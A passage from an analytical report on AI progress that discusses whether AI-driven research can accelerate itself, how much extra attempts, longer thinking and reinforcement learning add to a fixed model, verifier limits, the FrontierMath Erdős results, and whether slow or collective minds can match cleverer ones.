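Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. One study found a σ of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. If AI research were like that, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make it only about six times as fast.

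Forethought argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, so nobody knows whether the formula still holds when labour grows a millionfold. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. These are only guesses, but six is already above the highest possible speed in the manufacturing case. People can also reorganise their work over time to use whatever they have most of, and studies of longer periods find higher values of ρ.

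Forethought's best argument is that research depends on experiments rather than on computation itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Scale-dependent algorithms weaken this argument, because an idea that helps only large models may look useless in a small experiment. Forethought replies that companies' largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computation. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. Josephson answers that today's "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of the best chips, which would have been a vast amount of computation a few years ago.

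Gundlach's experiments offer some support to each side. Gundlach found the Transformer's growing advantage by testing tiny models of several sizes and extending the trend. So small experiments can reveal that an idea's benefit depends on scale, but someone who tested only the smallest size would have seen a gain of about eight times instead of several hundred.

Nobody has measured σ for AI research well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. A company could measure it by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computation, but this would be expensive. Cunningham's group suggests a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computation, and with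 both.

They also look for a simpler method that doesn't require σ. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and research leads to better algorithms. They ask whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and rises by about 15 points when effective compute grows tenfold. On this scale, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better, because both have been roughly tripling every year.

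If each extra point on the index makes research 15% more productive, the 0.065 points gained from a 1% improvement in algorithms add 1% to research effort. Algorithms then improve by another 1%, and the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that each point currently adds about 9%, though this figure seems to be rising. At 9%, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and the extra gains die out.

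The 15% threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve by 2.1 times a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2012–2023, the threshold rises to 23%. If they improve by 10 times a year, it falls to 7%, which is below the 9%, so the loop would already be strong enough. The 9% is uncertain too. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times for one of its models.

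Even a loop that is strong enough at first might not stay strong enough. Suppose training has two steps that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a million times more efficient would cut the total resources needed by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, than with designing a new kind of network.

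They describe another way to estimate how capability affects research. Older measurements imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of an AI researcher. By their formula, a point can then make research 9% more productive only if at least 30% of all research spending goes to running AI researchers. They think the share is still low, so either the older measurements understate the value of capability or the 9% is too high. The companies haven't published the spending figures that would help show which.

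## How much can a fixed model gain from more attempts or longer thinking?

Users of a trained model can let it make more attempts at a problem or think for longer before it answers. Both use more *inference compute*, the computation used to run a trained model, and neither changes the model itself.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is therefore

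1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

The same formula gives Karl's chances when he dials at random, with p = 1/10,000. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63% if p is 1%, but only 0.01% if p is one in a million.

If each attempt has a small chance p of solving a problem, reaching a 63% chance of success takes about 1/p attempts, and reaching 95% takes about three times as many. A model whose p is ten times as high therefore needs a tenth of the attempts. On any one problem, a better model reduces the attempts needed by the same factor whatever the target chance, but that factor may be ten on one problem and a million on another.

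*Coverage*, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It is the average of the formula's values over all the problems in a test.

### From one problem to a whole benchmark

The curve for a single problem is steep. With p = 1%, the chance of success rises from 10% after ten attempts to nearly 100% after a thousand. A benchmark usually mixes problems of very different difficulty, which makes its curve much smoother. The last column is for a benchmark with five equal groups of problems, in which p is 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

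| Attempts | Coverage if p is 1% for every problem | Coverage with a spread of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 93% |

When the problems are spread widely in difficulty, most tenfold increases in attempts add about 20 points, because each brings one more group of problems within reach. The steady gain depends on the choice of problems as much as on the model. If the benchmark had no problems that the model solves in between 0.001% and 1% of attempts, the curve would be nearly flat in the middle.

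Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such curves with the models of that time. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and competition programming, and 250 attempts at fixing bugs in real software.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competition programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
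| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

With repeated attempts, a weaker model solved more of the software faults than the best system of the time, which solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Across the whole benchmark, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of the faults, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

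Brown and colleagues found that the formula c ≈ exp(a × k<sup>b</sup>) fits most of their coverage curves, where a and b are constants for each model and task. They also noticed that when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family have curves of the same shape, shifted sideways. So on a given task, a weaker model in the family needs roughly a fixed multiple of a better model's attempts to reach the same coverage, whatever that coverage is. This is the simple case of method B′, where ability is the product of intelligence and resources.

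How much a model gains from more attempts depends on the task. With equal computation, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved more problems on three mathematics benchmarks than one with 70 billion, because it could make more attempts. In competition programming, the larger model almost always solved more with the same computation. Eight Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

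### When attempts repeat the same mistake

More attempts help less if they share a mistake. Suppose a model starts each attempt with a plan, and one plan in ten is sound. If an attempt succeeds 10% of the time with a sound plan and never with an unsound one, its overall chance of success is 1%. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63% if each starts with a new plan, but only about 10% if they all follow the same plan, because they all fail if that plan is unsound. A model that misreads the question in the same way every time will fail on every attempt.

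A model's score on one attempt doesn't show how much it would gain from more attempts. One model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Both average 1% on a single attempt. After a hundred attempts per problem, the first would have solved about 63% of the problems at least once, and the second still only 1%.

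In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the attempts differed only because the models choose their tokens partly at random. The researchers suggest adding variety in other ways. For example, the programming system AlphaCode varied the information it gave the model with each attempt, and its results kept improving up to a million attempts per problem.

In theory, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will eventually produce every possible answer. So would a program that picks tokens at random, but it would need about 10<sup>500</sup> attempts to produce a particular 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000. Repeated attempts are practical only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is high enough to find an answer within an affordable budget.

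### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, but the user still has to find the correct answer. For one Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting one answer automatically, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the answers. Over the same increase in attempts, the best success rate from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. When they read some of the model's correct answers to easier problems, over 90% of the reasoning was sound, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

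A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on what resampling can achieve. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. If every correct answer passes and the user takes the first one that does, that answer is correct with probability

c / (c + f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If c is 1% and f is 0.5%, the accepted answer is right two thirds of the time, whether the budget is a thousand attempts or a billion. A larger budget only makes it more likely that some answer passes, so this model can never match one that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

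Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with short programming tasks that have both an ordinary set of tests and a much more thorough one. They generated at least 200 programs per task for one benchmark and 50 for another, using the ordinary tests as the verifier and the thorough tests to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed the ordinary tests. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model of the time. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program also turned fractions into whole numbers, which the ordinary tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

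Wrong answers also become more common among the accepted ones as the number of attempts grows. Each attempt is as good as the last, but easy tasks usually get a passing program early, which leaves mostly hard tasks for later attempts. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and an attempt at one is right 90% of the time and wrong but passing 1% of the time. For the hard tasks, the figures are 1% and 2%. On the first attempt, only about 3% of the programs that pass are wrong. By the tenth, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong.

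If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a working one does good, it is best in this example to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues' data gave a similarly low limit at the same ratio, with the best number of attempts being five or fewer for all four models they show. If faulty programs do enough harm, it is best not to use the model at all.

The ceiling depends on both the verifier and the model, so a better verifier can raise it. Most of the gap in these experiments came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and a user could spend some of the budget on better tests instead of more attempts. A proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, which removes the ceiling. Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected at least one solution known to be correct. Such rejections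 make the search longer, but they limit which problems can be solved only if the tests reject every correct answer the model can produce.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or save attempts?

Developers also use verifiers during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a verifier checks the answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model before this step is the *base model*. The training clearly raises the success rate of a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it enables the model to solve anything that the base model couldn't solve with more attempts.

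*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

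Both can happen at once. Suppose training makes the model rely mostly on the approach that works for problem A but is useless for problem B.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

These budget curves cross, as Karl's and Ruth's do, so which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can run and check.

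Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Guessing could work on one of the benchmarks, a mathematics competition called AIME, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and on an easier benchmark it did so for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

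Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and can't go beyond what the base models can do. The first claim is well supported for the models they tested, but the second is too strong. In a sense every answer is already present in every model, because the model gives it at least a tiny probability. Training that raised p from one in a million to one half would give users an ability they didn't have before, even if it only made existing answers more probable.

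The case is even stronger for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it completes the task 37% of the time. Without that modest gain in reliability, the model would need about 14,000 times as many attempts to get the same number of successes.

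Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model. In their training runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If p is one in a million, eight attempts will almost never include a success for the training to reinforce. A curriculum, which starts with easier problems and works up to harder ones, might get around this by raising p before the hard problems arrive. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond its base model. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, also argues that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. It gives many of METR's long tasks as examples, but doesn't compare coverage as Yue and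 colleagues did.

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, one method did keep a model's success rate well above its base model's for any number of attempts. This method, *distillation*, trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Those solutions contained information that the weaker model would rarely or never have produced by itself.

### Thinking for longer

A hundred separate attempts are parallel work, like that of Karl and his ninety-nine friends. A model that thinks a hundred times as long does serial work, in which each step can use the results of earlier ones, so it can find an error, go back and try something else. Brown and colleagues had models make each attempt without seeing the others, but they suggest that showing a model its earlier attempts and the verifier's feedback might help.

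Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. If it can check only the finished solution, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so solving the problem takes about 10,000 steps on average. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about 20. A thousand machines making complete attempts in parallel would finish sooner, in the time it takes to do ten steps, but they would use far more computation than checking each step, and more than a third of the time none of them would succeed.

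The advantage of serial work depends on whether the model can detect its mistakes. If it can't, every later step builds on the error, and a fresh attempt would be a better use of the same computation.

Language models especially need to work serially because they can do only a limited amount of computation per token. A model that has to carry out a million squarings can't do them all before writing its next token, so it writes down intermediate results and continues from those. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit many more steps into each token. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer outputs well. Training and longer thinking therefore partly depend on each other, and a model that can't reason coherently for more than a page gains little from being allowed to write a hundred.

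Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time, but the answer isn't known.

### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can often get the same result with more training and less thinking, or the reverse. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured this trade-off in the board game Hex. He trained many networks of different sizes and let them search through different numbers of future positions before each move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until almost no search remained.

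A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every use. Suppose a model costs $1 million to train and $1.50 per use. At the Hex rate, ten times the training would cost $10 million and cut the cost per use to 10 cents. The developer would recover the extra $9 million after about 6.4 million uses. If the model will answer only a thousand questions, it is cheaper to train it less and let it think for longer.

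Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates a much worse return on training for language models that reason at length. He compared OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models and found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, whereas at the Hex rate it would take only about 50 times as much training.

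His estimate starts from two charts of AIME results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. With a hundred times the inference compute, its score rose from around 20% to around 80%. With a hundred times the reinforcement learning, it rose from around 33% to around 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so the full rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. (A straight line through these rounded percentages gives only about 4,000.) *How well does RL scale?*, a post with the same argument, adds a chart for the next model, o3, whose score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training.

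Ord infers that the easy gains from reinforcement learning are ending. The compute used for it could grow quickly at first because it started from a very small amount, but further increases of this size will soon be impractical. Most future gains from this approach will then have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model.

Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more inference is often the better use of resources. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis. Better training algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

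If 100 times the inference could replace 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, a model from before that training could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that something like this can work for short mathematics problems, if somebody picks out the correct attempts. It is much less plausible for tasks that take hours, because the model first has to learn to use a long stretch of thought. Ord's charts come from models that had already learned some of this, so they may not show what happens with much less training.

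### Does longer thinking stay expensive?

Epoch AI's main reply is that the price falls quickly. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast.

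These savings come from cheaper hardware, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and reasoning that uses fewer tokens. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow down, because there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Ord and Epoch AI are largely answering different questions. Someone who wants the hardest task models can do next year done that same year may always face a large bill, while someone who can wait for that task to become routine may not. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models are also completing larger tasks, which take more work for anybody, so a rising bill doesn't have to mean that they need ever more computation to succeed at tasks of a given size.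 A person who spends a year on a book isn't thinking less efficiently than one who spends an hour on a letter. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably isn't due to unsustainable growth in inference compute.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Reports of impressive AI results in mathematics often omit the number of failed attempts or the cost, so readers can learn little from them about how much extra computation helps. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures, all posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so false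 positives are unlikely.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. One of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol, costs about half as much per token as Astra, so it could use about twice as many tokens for the same $300. At this budget, using the better model helped much more than doubling the number of tokens.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom accidentally gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget per attempt, and it solved only one more conjecture. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so their software used Sol's, and Astra's unsuccessful attempts ran until they had cost $545–572. They left the additional conjecture, which Astra solved for $405, out of the official score.

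Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different tools.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The official run solved two conjectures for roughly $20,000. All the attempts together solved five for over $220,000, about eleven times as much. The attempts weren't systematic, and some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again, so these figures don't reliably show how the number of solved conjectures grows with budget.

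The table shows that the conjectures vary greatly in difficulty. Astra solved two every time and 56 not at all. If its average chance of success on those 56 were 2% per attempt, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be only about 3%. The average is therefore probably lower, though Astra could still have a fair chance on a few of them. More attempts would help with conjectures like 548 and 571, but the rest could require a great many more.

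Conjecture 126 illustrates the difference between longer thinking and more attempts. Every successful attempt cost at least $154 and took at least eight hours. Three attempts capped at $100 each would have cost as much as one $300 attempt and might well have all failed, although a model that knows it has a smaller budget may work differently.

A perfect verifier adds work, because the proof must be written in a form it can check. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. Some of the failures at $300 may therefore be failures to write the proof in Lean rather than to find it.

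By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Without knowing how much those proofs cost and how many attempts failed, we can't tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

### General cleverness

In *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*, the mathematician Terence Tao doubts that current tools can reach general intelligence, but thinks that a weaker and still valuable "general cleverness" is becoming real. He means the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which may involve chance, brute force or tricks from the training data. In this report, cleverness means the quality of a method, so Tao's "general cleverness" is closer to problem-solving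 ability, however a system achieves it.

Tao says cleverness and intelligence in his sense tend to go together in people but much less so in AI tools. He suggests treating the tools as random generators of sometimes clever and often useful ideas. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports his view that such methods are especially successful when strict tests filter out wrong results.

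This describes Gemma-2B well, since it solved 7% of the programming problems with 10,000 attempts and almost none with a single attempt. It fits Astra's work on conjecture 74 less well, because a generator of occasional lucky ideas should succeed only occasionally, and Astra disproved the conjecture in all six attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. But each attempt took between five and nineteen hours, and the model could check its proofs in Lean along the way, so each may have involved a lot of trial and error.

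## Can many limited minds, or one slow mind with enough time, match a cleverer one?

If a model can solve harder problems by thinking for longer, perhaps a slow mind with unlimited time could solve anything a cleverer mind can. An argument from the theory of computation supports this. Some also hope that many people of limited ability could match a cleverer mind by dividing the work.

### The universality argument

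In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate all the others if somebody writes their rules on its tape. Computers can do this too, up to the limits of their memory, and so can a person with a pencil and paper. The argument then goes like this:

1. For any mind, there is a program that would give the same answers.
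2. Every program consists of simple steps, such as reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol.
3. Anyone who can follow rules and keep notes can carry out these steps.
4. So with enough time and paper, such a person can carry out a cleverer mind's program and get the same answers.
5. Therefore, minds differ only in speed and memory.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this idea in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up for that, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If Rees means that we lack something no tool could provide, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that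 the world can't be explained, which Deutsch likens to appealing to the supernatural.

Deutsch's conclusion requires more than the ability to run any program, since a laptop can do that without explaining anything. The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity* presents this ability as only the first step of his argument. Deutsch also claims that a mind either can create explanations or can't, and that any mind that can is able to explain anything explicable. He holds part of this view tentatively, because he knows of no good argument for levels in between. Our past success at explaining things is weak evidence for the view, because we might not notice the things we can't think of.

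### What the slow mind still lacks

Suppose Ruth writes down how to open the lock, and Karl follows her instructions. He opens it as fast as she does, but only because she has given him her method. The universality argument shows that a slow mind can follow a good method, but not that all minds have equally good methods, so it doesn't follow that minds differ only in speed and memory.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines giving a monkey an incredibly fast computer. The monkey knows it wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. Similarly, a person who doesn't know a cleverer mind's program would have to search for it, and each unknown bit of the program can double the length of the search.

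Even with the program, the person may be far too slow. By Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate per neuron, simulating one second of a human brain takes about 86 billion operations. Someone who carries out one operation per second would need about 2,700 years, or about 27 trillion years by the highest estimate. A cleverer mind's program might be more efficient than a brain, but nobody knows by how much.

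People also make mistakes. One commenter concluded that humans are too inaccurate to imitate a Turing machine. Another, who had tried imitating one in a class, thought that even a massive team would struggle. A third replied that one can design the calculation to tolerate errors. If a person gets one step in twenty wrong at random, they can do each step 35 times and take the majority result. The chance of any mistake in 86 billion steps is then less than one in a thousand, though the work takes 35 times as long. Repeating steps doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time.

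Finally, the person may not understand the answer. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, but even if they are right, the man doesn't. Not understanding hardly matters to someone who only needs the answer to a sum, but it matters a lot to anyone who has to apply the answer to a new problem. It also matters a lot for Deutsch's claim, which is about what people can understand.

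### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things other animals can't. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that a quality superintelligence must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

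The three forms of superintelligence differ in which tasks they can do well directly. But Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the other two, so all three have the same *indirect reach*. This is plausible if they have enough time and can do research. By the same reasoning, though, humans would have the same indirect reach as any superintelligence we could build. Indirect reach therefore covers what an agent might eventually bring about, not which problems it can solve with its current resources.

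If a speed superintelligence is just a fast human, is a quality superintelligence just an even faster one? A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* answers that doubling a mind's speed halves the time for every task, while a better method can make one particular task suddenly much faster. Somebody who switches to a better method can solve far larger problems without thinking any faster.

*Superintelligence 5* also compares speed with numbers. A person whose mind runs ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once are only a bit faster than one. A fast mind can do ten people's work in turn, so it should generally do at least as well as a comparable group. A group whose members know different things is the exception, though a single fast mind could also vary its approach.

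In another online discussion, one participant argued that there is no "gap-in-kind" between our reasoning and a superintelligence's, because it would just have more resources to do the same things. He said intelligence depends on computing speed, memory, and the power to compress and generalise from data. But he added that compressing and generalising well requires solving difficult algorithmic problems. One of his three factors is therefore a matter of method rather than resources.

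### What groups can solve by numbers

Whether a large group can replace a clever individual depends on how the members' work combines. If ten people each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, and one success is enough, they succeed 65% of the time. If a task has ten steps, and ten people each get their own step right 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 35% of the time.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that when voters judge independently, a large enough majority is almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if each is right less than half the time.

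| People | One success is enough, 10% each | Majority vote, 60% each | Majority vote, 40% each | Everyone must succeed, 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 11 | 69% | 75% | 25% | 31% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 98% | 2% | 0.002% |

Real voters often rely on the same evidence. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each voter is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each voter is right only 20% of the time. The average voter is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 of them is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more voters doesn't help.

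Extra people can also make a chain of steps more reliable. If three people do each of the ten steps and take the majority answer, the whole task succeeds 75% of the time instead of 35%. With five people per step, it succeeds 92% of the time. This works only if somebody knows how to divide the task into steps.

### Groups and their best members

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to individuals and to groups of four. On one river-crossing puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals and 3 of 5 groups succeeded. In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed a simple theory that could explain such a difference even if group members didn't help each other think. In their theory, a group succeeds whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone. The chance of this is given by the same formula as for repeated attempts by one model. If each person has a 3 in 21 chance, at least one of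 four succeeds 46% of the time. Shaw's groups did somewhat better, but five groups are too few to tell whether that was luck.

The model gives later experiments a fair baseline. A group that does worse than the model predicts is losing correct answers that its members would have found alone, and a group that does better is gaining something from working together.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Of the students working alone, 9% chose correctly, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Lorge and Solomon's formula predicts only about 40% for the groups, so discussion helped. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) asked people to work out which letters stood for which digits. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone,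 but groups of five did no better than groups of three.

Groups do badly at brainstorming. In 1958 Donald Taylor and colleagues found that four people working alone produced, between them, nearly twice as many different ideas as a group of four. One reason is that only one person in a group can speak at a time. In the logic puzzle, by contrast, a member who sees the answer can explain why it is right. The others then check it, and can also correct a solution that is only partly right.

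### Does a larger society solve harder problems?

Science is group problem solving on a much larger scale. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so by his count the total number of advances didn't grow. He blamed poor organisation, because scientists can read only a tiny share of what others publish.

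Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. Blaming poor organisation seems to imply that science would go just as fast if we cut it back to its size in 1700, which he doubted. Lists of famous advances also undercount smaller results that later discoveries need. The estimate therefore suggests that progress grows much more slowly than the number of scientists, but it doesn't show that extra scientists achieve nothing.

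Groups also accumulate knowledge, which becomes a resource for later generations. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work, argues that people copy nearly everything clever they do. Few people would invent counting to a hundred by themselves, and the Romans never came up with the numerals we use. Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit lived because the explorers didn't know how to hunt and build there. The essay concludes that an individual can hardly become much more intelligent than the surrounding culture.

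These examples are good evidence that knowledge can replace individual cleverness. But the essay goes too far in claiming that individual humans are little or no more intelligent than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees raised among people didn't learn to talk or do algebra. The essay attributes the difference to a human instinct to imitate, but being much better at learning from others is itself a better method.

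### A tree of people who consult copies of themselves

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a thought experiment about how much adding more minds could achieve. A person called Hugh has to answer a question and can ask copies of himself smaller questions. Each copy can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In an interview, Filan and Barnes (2021) discuss it as a model of a good answer, meaning what a human would say with more resources and more time to think.

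The idea comes from AI safety research. It is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. If a tree of ten-minute workers could solve hard problems, developers could train an AI to imitate one worker and then use many copies of it.

Adding up a million numbers suits the tree well. If each copy can add only ten numbers, 100,000 copies add ten each, 10,000 more each add ten of those results, and so on up to Hugh. This takes 111,111 people, and none of them sees more than ten numbers.

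A tree can even do work in which each step depends on the last. To carry out a million steps of a program, Hugh asks one copy for the result after 500,000 steps, then gives that result to another copy, who works out the rest. Each copy divides its share the same way until each has only one step to do, which takes about 20 levels. So the tree can carry out any program whose intermediate results are short enough to pass on.

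In this sense, every problem that a program can solve divides into easy parts, but somebody has to know the program. The open question is whether people who don't know how to solve a problem can find a useful way to divide it when none of them has time to learn much about it.

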